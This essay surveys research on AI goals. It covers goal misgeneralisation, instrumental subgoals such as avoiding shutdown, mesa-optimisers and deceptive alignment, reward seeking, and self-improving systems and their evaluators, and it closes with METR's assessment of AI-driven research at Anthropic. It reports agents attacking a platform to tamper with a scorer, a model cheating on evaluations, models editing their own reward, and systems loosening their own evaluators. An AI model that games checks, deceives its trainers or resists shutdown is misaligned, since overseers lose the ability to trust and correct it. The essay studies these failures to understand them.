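### Goal misgeneralisation

Specification gaming raises a system's score. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, a system learns a goal that matched the reward during training, then keeps pursuing it in new situations where doing so brings little or no reward.

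The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. The reward already specified exactly what the researchers wanted, so writing a better one would not have helped.

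Scores alone can make this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59% of levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training fixes the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies depend on someone noticing that the coin was always on the right. People may not know which of the many such coincidences in a language model's training data matter.

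Researchers have more recently looked for general remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes games in which a mouse has to find cheese. In one, agents that learned the wrong goal went to the corner where the cheese had usually been, even though the training never rewarded reaching the corner itself. The proposed remedy concentrates training on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. If the cheese is in the middle and the mouse goes to the corner, the regret is large, so the agent trains on more levels like it. This reduces the problem, provided the training program can generate such levels.

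Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then another. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Twelve learned a single target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 went on to a second stage of training, usually with a different target. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

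Agents trained on one target and then another kept some preference for the first target's features, even when the second stage never rewarded them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and valued the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the targets could considerably change an agent's final preferences.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither reward specified which feature should count, so the choice depended on the network and the details of its training. Even so, Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history, using a model with only a few variables.

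Language models also train in several stages, so an early stage might influence what a later one produces. But these agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, so they are poor evidence of how strong the effect is in a language model.

### Subgoals that serve many ends

A system can also act against its makers' wishes while pursuing exactly the final goal they gave it. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, so the passenger gives the destination and the car works out the subgoals.

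Some subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final goal. Researchers call them convergent instrumental goals. An agent can usually do more with money, computing power and access to other systems, and it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. Suppose an agent gets outcome A if it accepts shutdown and can choose among B, C and D if it keeps running. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it was built to prefer, it does better by staying on in three cases out of four.

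Developers don't choose goals at random. They can reward an agent for accepting shutdown, and most tasks are too short for resisting it to be worthwhile. The example shows only why people would have to deliberately train agents to accept shutdown, with the same risk that an agent learns something slightly different from what they intended.

Knowing how the evaluator works is also useful for many tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The most common motive that METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

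Maier and colleagues combine convergent subgoals with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it. They argue that strong enough optimisation will probably turn small errors in an AI system's goal into actions its developers oppose, and that the system will then resist correction. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause this, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. The danger is possible, but the argument assumes the errors are of a kind that grows with optimisation. They call this the plausible default but haven't shown it for any actual system.

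Training can also turn a subgoal into a goal of its own. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, agents used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though they had no use for the extra ones.

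### Learned optimisers

These experiments don't show what happens inside the system. An agent that runs to the right might have learned a set of reflexes, or it might represent a goal and search for ways to reach it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would work.

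Gradient descent, itself an optimiser, could produce a network that also runs a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write the loss or reward, but the mesa-objective comes from training, which keeps whatever objective led to good results on the examples.

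A goal can go wrong in two ways. The written objective may not match what people want, which is the outer alignment problem, or the mesa-objective may not match the written one, which is the inner alignment problem. In a maze where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. An agent that searches for red things would look aligned in that maze, but it would stop seeking the doors if they were painted blue.

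A mesa-optimiser might also pursue the training objective only as a means to its own. If it could predict that low scores would lead to changes in its parameters, and avoiding those changes served its own objective, it could score well during training and behave differently later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It combines a misgeneralised goal with a convergent subgoal, and good test results can't rule it out because a deceptively aligned system would also produce them.

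METR described GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour as partly reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably have noticed worse tendencies as well. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model could get the same test result by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better.

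Because the definition concerns internal structure, behaviour alone can't show whether a system is a mesa-optimiser. The CoinRun agent fits the theory's description of a learned goal, but a simple rule for moving right would also explain its behaviour. The theory is most useful for showing that a correct objective doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. It doesn't establish how often training produces an internal search, and the researchers who proposed it said the conditions for this were very poorly understood.

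### What reward does

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward during training makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations, and that this can happen without the system caring about the reward itself.

Turner gives the example of a robot that picks up rubbish. A person presses a button to reward the robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, and training strengthens the computations that led to that, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. Later, the robot becomes able to work out that it could trigger the reward by pressing the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because it has learned to put rubbish away, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead. Similarly, a person who knows that a drug is extremely rewarding may avoid it because they don't want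 to become addicted.

People often reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the target in every maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

This answer works well for the robot, because reward always coincided with doing the task in its training. It works less well for a language model that learns to program, because unit tests can pass faulty code, so a model that aims to pass the tests can get more reward than one that aims to write working code. Training could therefore favour something closer to aiming at the score. In 2022 Turner hadn't analysed models that start from language training, and he has since said that reward-seeking is more likely than he thought, partly because such models already have a concept of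 reward.

A model that writes the expected test answers into its code is gaming the specification, but it may not be pursuing the reward signal itself. Researchers could test this by making the model choose between finishing a task for no reward and getting the reward with the task unfinished. Turner claims that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce systems that reliably choose the reward. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic gradually steered one of its models towards editing its own reward, and the model did so in well under 1% of trials. This result supports Turner's claim, though newer models have had much more reinforcement learning.

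### Whether models have coherent preferences

Some researchers think language models already have values that nobody specified. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders.

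They tested whether the models' preferences were transitive, meaning that a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Random answers would violate this rule in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models violated it in less than 1%.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

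Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. This formula described the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including cases in which a model valued AI systems above people.

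The consistency is real evidence of structure, but there are several reasons to doubt that it amounts to a set of values:

- The models had to pick an option, so they couldn't say that they didn't care or that the question made no sense.
- Averaging over the two orders can hide a strong effect of order. If a model picks the parrot every time it comes first and 20% of the time it comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild liking for parrots.
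- The answers are stated preferences. A model may say that it prefers an outcome and do nothing to bring it about when it works as an agent.
- People's writing already ranks many outcomes fairly consistently. A larger model may be better at reproducing that ranking without adopting it.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that the models do more than repeat biases in their training data, and they report finding representations of the utilities inside the models. Such representations would be stronger evidence than the models' answers alone, but a model might need an internal ranking of outcomes just to predict what people will say about them.

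Coherence may also be easy to produce. Brown and Young gave each object in their mazes a single score. In 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training had not required consistent choices between two objects, and these small networks had learned little beyond a preference for certain shapes and colours. A coherent ranking can guide behaviour, as it did in the mazes, but it doesn't show that a system has considered what to value.

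### Departing from a goal and choosing one

People write the objectives, but a trained system can pursue something else. The claim that humans set AI's goals is therefore false if it refers to the finished system's behaviour. This doesn't mean that the system set its own goals. The CoinRun agent headed for the right-hand wall instead of the coin it was rewarded for reaching because of where the coin had been in training. It did not compare the two and choose the wall.

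In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig notes that engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, while philosophers reserve the word for the ability to decide for oneself what to aim at. Many writers on AI risk have argued that a rational machine would never change its final goal, because doing so would make the present goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig replies that this argument rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are, and that a general AI could well revise its final goal as it came to understand the world better.

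A system built to preserve as many species as possible might learn that biologists define "species" in several incompatible ways. Its original goal doesn't include a definition, so the system can't simply protect that goal from change. This seems to be a good objection to the idea that a final goal must stay fixed, but one could reasonably reply that the system is only working out what its old goal meant rather than choosing a new one.

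Chai and Railton also think that machines could in principle set their own ends. They describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the world, having or acquiring goals, planning and learning. Autonomy is the capacity to use these other capacities without outside control. Current AI agents mostly receive their final goals from people and choose only subgoals and plans. But agents in nature, including people, also change their final goals, so Chai and Railton don't think agency requires goals to come from outside.

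To show that a system had chosen a final goal, researchers would have to rule out the simpler explanations. Suppose they train an agent to raise crop yields in a simulated valley, and it begins to protect the river even when this costs it some of the harvest:

- If a clean river raises later harvests, protecting it is a subgoal. Researchers could remove that benefit and see whether the agent still does it.
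- If the river was always clean when harvests were good, the agent may have learned the wrong goal. Researchers could train new agents with the river's condition varied independently of the reward.
- If the agent learned from text that praises clean rivers, it may be following the text. Researchers could remove such passages and train again, though this would be very hard for a language model, whose training text recommends almost every goal people have ever had.

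If the agent still protected the river after all this, researchers would need to find out how the preference arose. They would look for signs that the agent had represented and compared both goals, then check whether changing the reasons it considered also changed its decision. Asking the agent wouldn't be enough, since a language model can write a convincing account of a choice it never made. None of the coin, maze or survey experiments tested for anything like this.

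Training may have supplied the standard the agent used to compare the two goals, but the agent could still have chosen between them. People's standards come from outside them too, and most people would say that a banker who retrains as a nurse chose to do so. A sceptic could still say that the agent's standard was its real final goal all along.

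## Whether automated design can do without a human measure of success

A program that searches for better algorithms needs a score to compare them. If a second program searches for better scores, it needs another score to compare those. This regress is probably the best support for the claim that automating algorithm design does not remove the human role.

Suppose a delivery company runs a search for route-planning methods and scores each method by the fuel it uses. The winning method saves fuel by leaving remote customers waiting for days. The company adds a second search, which tries scores that combine fuel and delay in different proportions and keeps the one that produces the most repeat orders. Repeat orders may also be a poor measure, since customers with no other courier will order again even if the service is bad. A third search could look for a better measure, but it would need its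 own criterion for comparing measures.

A real system has a limited number of levels, so its chain of measures must either end at one that none of its searches chose or form a loop, as when a judge helps to pick the next judge. Even in a loop, something had to supply the first judge. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the searches don't choose everything. Whether a person has to supply the rest depends on what ends the chain.

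### Where the chain can end

| What ends the chain | In the delivery example | What people may still choose |
|---|---|---|
| A human judgement | A manager looks at the routes and picks the best | The verdict itself |
| A formal checker | A program proves that no van ever carries too much | What the program has to prove |
| A measurement of the world | Vans drive the routes and a gauge records the fuel | What to measure, and which readings are better |
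| Survival in competition | Companies with bad routes go bankrupt | The rules of the market |
| The system's own judgement | A language model says which routes look best | The model's training |

A formal checker can be completely reliable about what it checks, but somebody or something has to state the requirement, as with the median function described earlier. Li (2026) similarly argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that when a program passes a proof check or a benchmark, researchers may claim that it meets the stated constraints, but they need other evidence for a broader claim about the world. Measurements don't supply the goal either, since a fuel gauge doesn't show that using less fuel is better.

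Survival, by contrast, selects among candidates without anyone having to compare them. Companies with bad routes go out of business whether or not anyone thinks they should. The system's own judgement is the hardest case to classify, because a language model learned its standards largely from what people wrote. Its judgement may therefore combine those of many people without being any one person's.

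### How good the evaluator has to be

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that improve themselves or their outputs. They argue that every such system relies on some substitute for human judgement, and that the quality of that substitute sets the limit on how far the system can improve. They rank formal checkers as the most reliable substitute, followed by running code against tests, then trained judges, then a model's own confidence. In their reading of the papers, systems with better substitutes improve more, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on evaluators near the top of this ranking.

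One experiment in the survey tests the lowest level directly. Models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own answers ten times with no outside information. The amount of substantive change between versions fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart substantive change.

A judge can supervise work it could not do itself, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word. Someone who plays chess badly can still see who won. Mistakes also matter less if they are independent. If a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 94% of the time. But if the judge always prefers the longer answer, all five verdicts repeat the same mistake, and a search guided by those verdicts will find very long answers.

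Researchers have mostly worked on problems where good evaluators are easy to get. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at 45 recent self-improving systems in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. In 69% of them, the target was something a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical score.

Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields and sorted them by how people check work in each field. All but two were in fields that check work with tests, simulations or the reproduction of a published result. The exceptions were a loop in robotic handling and a narrow one that classifies legal charges. Language models do about as well on exam questions in economics, history and philosophy as in some fields that have loops, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why some fields have loops and others don't. How people check work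 still predicted the number of loops after the researchers allowed for differences in the models' knowledge.

Researchers may prefer experiments that are quick to score, so these counts don't show that a loop in history or philosophy would fail. Tan and colleagues want the field to move on to open questions, but they too tested their system on code and on science questions with fixed answers.

### SAGA

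SAGA, from Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, revises its objectives while it works. Scientists often begin with an incomplete score, which invites specification gaming, and they usually have to fix it by hand. SAGA automates this with four components:

1. A planner proposes objectives that suit the overall task.
2. An implementer writes a program to score each one.
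3. An optimiser searches for candidates with high scores.
4. An analyser looks for weaknesses in the results and reports them to the planner, which changes the objectives or their weights.

Scientists can take part in the planning and the analysis, take part only in the analysis, or leave both to the system.

In one task, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. It began with two objectives, high activity against the bacterium and low toxicity to people, and an instruction to avoid the structures of existing drugs. When Du and colleagues ran the optimiser without the other components, it raised predicted activity but worsened the properties that make a molecule usable as a drug. In the fully automatic mode, the analyser detected this conflict and found that many top candidates contained groups of atoms that the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added a score for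 stability in the body and another for drug-like properties.

Du and colleagues made and tested 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four stopped at least 80% of bacterial growth at a high dose when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane leaky. Only one of the four also did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. It is unlike any known antibiotic, but the researchers say it still needs to be more potent and better at entering bacteria.

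SAGA also designed small antibody fragments to bind PD-L1, a protein that cancer drugs target. Three of the 24 fragments tested in the laboratory bound it. The combined score SAGA had developed ranked these three above the rest better than chance would (p = 0.03), and no standard score did so on its own. This is the most direct evidence that SAGA improved the measure as well as the candidates, though three successes are very few to judge by.

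In a search for new magnets, SAGA proposed replacing an objective that people had given it, which penalised materials whose supply depends on a few producers. After feedback from scientists, SAGA suggested a score that penalises rare-earth elements directly.

People still set the overall task, the starting objectives and the measures that Du and colleagues used to judge the results. The laboratory tests didn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people chose to test for dead bacteria and healthy human cells. SAGA worked out what a stated aim required, much as a chemist would, but it didn't assess whether another antibiotic was needed. Working out those requirements is a real part of setting objectives, so it isn't true that people set every goal.

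### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve along with the agents they judge. The name refers to the biological idea that a species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of programs that edit their own code. Some of these programs do a task, such as writing scientific papers, and others judge the results.

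A changing judge makes scores hard to compare, since a paper may score higher only because the new judge is kinder. The system deals with this by dividing the search into periods:

1. One judge stays the same for the whole period and scores all the papers.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival judges and tests them on examples with known answers, such as real papers that people accepted or rejected.
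3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the judge only if it does better on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, and rescores old candidates when it needs them again.

The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, so that a judge doesn't win because of a few lucky verdicts. The estimate is 53% for a judge that got 8 of 10 examples right and 73% for one that got 80 of 100 right.

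On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, human-written tests scored the programs and an evolving code reviewer also assessed them. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search hadn't used, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search without an evolving reviewer.

Success in paper writing is harder to establish. At about the same search cost, the average acceptance rate from four automated reviewers rose from 21.8% with a fixed judge to 38.8% with an evolving one. The system had evolved one of the four reviewers. Without that reviewer, the average still rose, from 25.7% to 42.0%. But no person reviewed any of the papers, and the automated reviewers disagreed so widely that the average is weak evidence of the papers' quality. One accepted only 2% of the improved writer's papers, and another accepted 81%.

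In mathematics, the evolved proof writer's lead over a human-designed system depended on the grader that had evolved with it. The proof writer averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, and the human-designed system averaged 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues left that grader out, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively.

Iacob and colleagues also used the system to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the search with a fixed judge had accepted these 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They took the AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched human decisions 80% of the time. But this method assumes that the earlier reviewer was wrong to accept those papers, and no one had read them to check.

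People fixed the examples with known answers, the rule for replacing a judge and the software that records the scores. Iacob and colleagues needed the human examples because nothing would stop a judge from drifting if it could also rewrite the examples.

### Models that set and mark their own work

A model can also write its own exercises. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one language model as both setter and solver. The setter writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program on the input to get the output. The solver sees two of the three and must work out the missing one. The computer can check the answer, so nobody has to supply exercises or solutions.

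The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that the setter gets nothing if the solver always fails. The setter gets 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one try out of eight, and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. This favours problems that are hard but possible, and they get harder as the solver improves. With this training, a model with seven billion parameters gained an average of 15.2 percentage points across several mathematics tests, although all its exercises had been about programs.

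People fixed the programming language, the three types of exercise and the reward formula. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, so "zero" refers only to the exercises. Chen and colleagues call this family of methods the closest thing so far to a curriculum that a model generates for itself, and say it works very well where a program can check the answers.

Instead of using the computer's check, R-Zero, also from 2025, has the solver answer each question several times and counts the most common answer as correct. One four-billion-parameter model trained this way gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that a stronger model judged correct fell from 79% to 63%.

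Voting can make a model worse. If the model gives the right answer to a question 35% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote and training makes it more likely. The survey describes a related problem in models that use their own confidence as a reward, where training most strongly reinforces the mistakes they are surest of. Setters can also settle on a narrow range of questions that reliably earn the reward, which leaves the solver little new to learn.

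In 2024, researchers at Meta had a model judge its own answers to open-ended requests and trained it to prefer the ones it rated higher. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by another OpenAI model. People had written the examples that first taught it how to answer and how to judge.

Self-judging doesn't always work this well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a later experiment in which a model came to approve 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct according to a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Other companies' models, used as judges, accepted many of the same wrong answers, so they may not provide an independent check.

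### How researchers measure the gains

The experiment just described is one of several cases in a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of how researchers test such claims. They searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that mentioned recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. Of the 173 they found, 114 reported a working system with results, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving.

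For each paper, they recorded 30 items, including which score guided the system's choices and which score supported the main result. A language model proposed the first set of codes. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174.

In 8 of the 90 papers, the main result came entirely from the score that the system had used to select its changes, and in another 21 it came partly from that score, for a total of 32%. The figure was 45% in the sample that people checked, which also included some papers that cited recursive self-improvement only as motivation. The language model had made the evidence look stronger than it was, a small example of the problem the study is about.

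A gain on the selection score can come from luck alone. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that do nothing, and each score has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. If the system accepts every change that beats the best score so far, on average it will accept about four changes and finish with a score about five points above the first. On new tasks, the average gain would be zero.

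A flaw in the evaluator can mislead a system in the same way. In one robotics project, the system accepted a change only after the change passed repeated tests, including one on a task held out of training. The robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object counted any position within a certain distance as a success, and the robot had learned to stop exactly at that distance. People repaired the surrounding software about twice for every change the system accepted.

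Fourteen of the 90 systems changed their own evaluator, test or marking guide, and eight of those reported no fixed outside standard for the changes. If the evaluator becomes more lenient, the scores rise even when the system hasn't improved.

A system can sometimes detect that its measure of success has gone wrong if it has another measure to compare it with. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu describes A-Evolve-Training, which ran several weeks of training experiments on a language model without human help. Its internal score reached record highs while its results on a public leaderboard stayed the same. The system then began to treat a high internal score as a reason to doubt a candidate. However, people had supplied the leaderboard, and the system had no comparable way to check whether the leaderboard itself was a good measure.

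The survey distinguishes judging a possible research direction from noticing that a question is no longer worth answering. Researchers can test how well a model judges research directions by comparing its judgments with those of expert reviewers. In one such test, with 1,099 research proposals, all twelve leading models were too optimistic. No benchmark yet tests the ability to notice that a question is no longer worth answering. The survey suggests giving systems outdated or badly chosen objectives and scoring them on whether they notice.

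### Curiosity as a reward

A machine can also explore without a task. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for finding things it can't yet predict. In the simplest version, the reward is the squared difference between the agent's prediction and what happened. As the agent learns to predict something, the reward for it shrinks, so the agent explores elsewhere.

This version fails on random events. Suppose the agent watches a coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so it keeps earning 0.25 on every toss. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the predictions. If the agent learns how a light switch works and its error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, it earns 0.24 and then moves on. It earns nothing from the coin, because its error there never falls.

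In 2018 researchers tested the simpler kind of reward in 54 environments, many of them Atari games, without giving the agents the score. The agents often scored well anyway. In many games, a player who dies goes back to the beginning, which earns a curious agent little reward because it already knows that part. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch channels, the agent made much slower progress.

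Humans set the agent's goal only in the limited sense that a person wrote the curiosity formula, since nobody chose what the agent would learn from it. People also contributed to its good scores, because game designers arrange for skilled players to see new things. In an environment that nobody had designed, a curious agent might learn a lot that was useless to people.

Researchers have since tried to give language models similar rewards for open-ended work, such as ones based on shifts in models' predictions. Chen, Wang and Qu say that none is yet as reliable as running code. They also cite a recent theory that builds on Schmidhuber's idea and treats a task as interesting if it is likely to help a system compress future data better.

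### Evolution without a designer

The strongest answer to the regress is Clune's example of evolution, which produced human brains without a designer. No one had to score the organisms, so the chain of measures ends with natural selection instead of a person's judgment.

Programs can evolve in a similar way. In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray released Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He wrote no score for them to maximise. His first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code. Programs that could resist the parasites then evolved. But the programs did not keep getting more complex, and complexity has levelled off in most later artificial worlds too.

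A search can even reach an objective more often when it isn't rewarded for getting closer to it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) evolved simulated robots to get through a maze full of dead ends. The maze was solved in 3 of 40 runs when they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they rewarded robots only for finishing somewhere new. Distance to the exit was misleading because a robot had to move away from the exit to get round the walls. Lehman and Stanley still chose to define "new" by position, and they knew where the exit was.

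To reproduce what evolution did, a machine would need a world in which organisms keep creating new problems for each other, and a form of heredity that can keep adding useful complexity. Nobody knows how to guarantee either. It would probably also need an enormous amount of compute. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that simulating the neurons of every animal since neurons first evolved would take about 10⁴¹ operations, not counting the animals' bodies and surroundings. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶. If that figure grew fivefold every year, it would reach Cotra's estimate in about twenty years.

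A good designer might need far less computing than evolution did, since evolution was wasteful and wasn't directed at producing intelligence. A designer could also need more. People can only look back from a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here doesn't show how likely it was.

Someone would still have to write the rules of the artificial world and pay for the computer. That could count as a human contribution, but it would be much smaller than choosing a goal. If intelligent organisms evolved there, people would have set none of their objectives and would have no reason to expect them to be useful. Evolution on Earth produced far more bacteria than organisms that can do mathematics. Anyone who wanted a better route planner from such a world would have to recognise one among everything else that had survived.

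## How much of AI research machines now do

Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is only part of research, though, and Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. The nonprofit METR tried to measure the speedup from inside the company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

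METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It saw data on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models.

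Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

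METR's estimate depends on which models it includes and how it analyses them. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

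METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growing compute still contributed to progress, but something else must explain the change of pace. By the estimates given earlier, training compute grows about fivefold a year and better algorithms add a gain of perhaps threefold, or 15-fold together. If index scores rise with the logarithm of that total, progress at twice the pace needs 15 × 15 = 225-fold growth a year. With compute still growing fivefold, better algorithms and data would have to supply the other 45-fold. At 1.4 times the old pace, they would have to supply only about ninefold. These growth rates are rough figures for the whole industry, but they suggest why METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. In a German translation of its report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that research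 has diminishing returns and has depended on growing compute.

METR attributes most of today's acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the pace had doubled, for example, Anthropic without AI would be working at 1.2 times its old pace. The 80% is a judgment rather than a measurement, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance, with researchers still in charge. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during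 the assessment.

Outsiders can't check most of these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

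METR also lists reasons its estimate may be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on vaguer ones. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated models' effect on real work.

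The wording of such estimates matters, as a dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models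 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Its *When AI builds itself* says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a note estimating what the increase might mean for research. Some of his colleagues reject the note's assumptions and conclusion.

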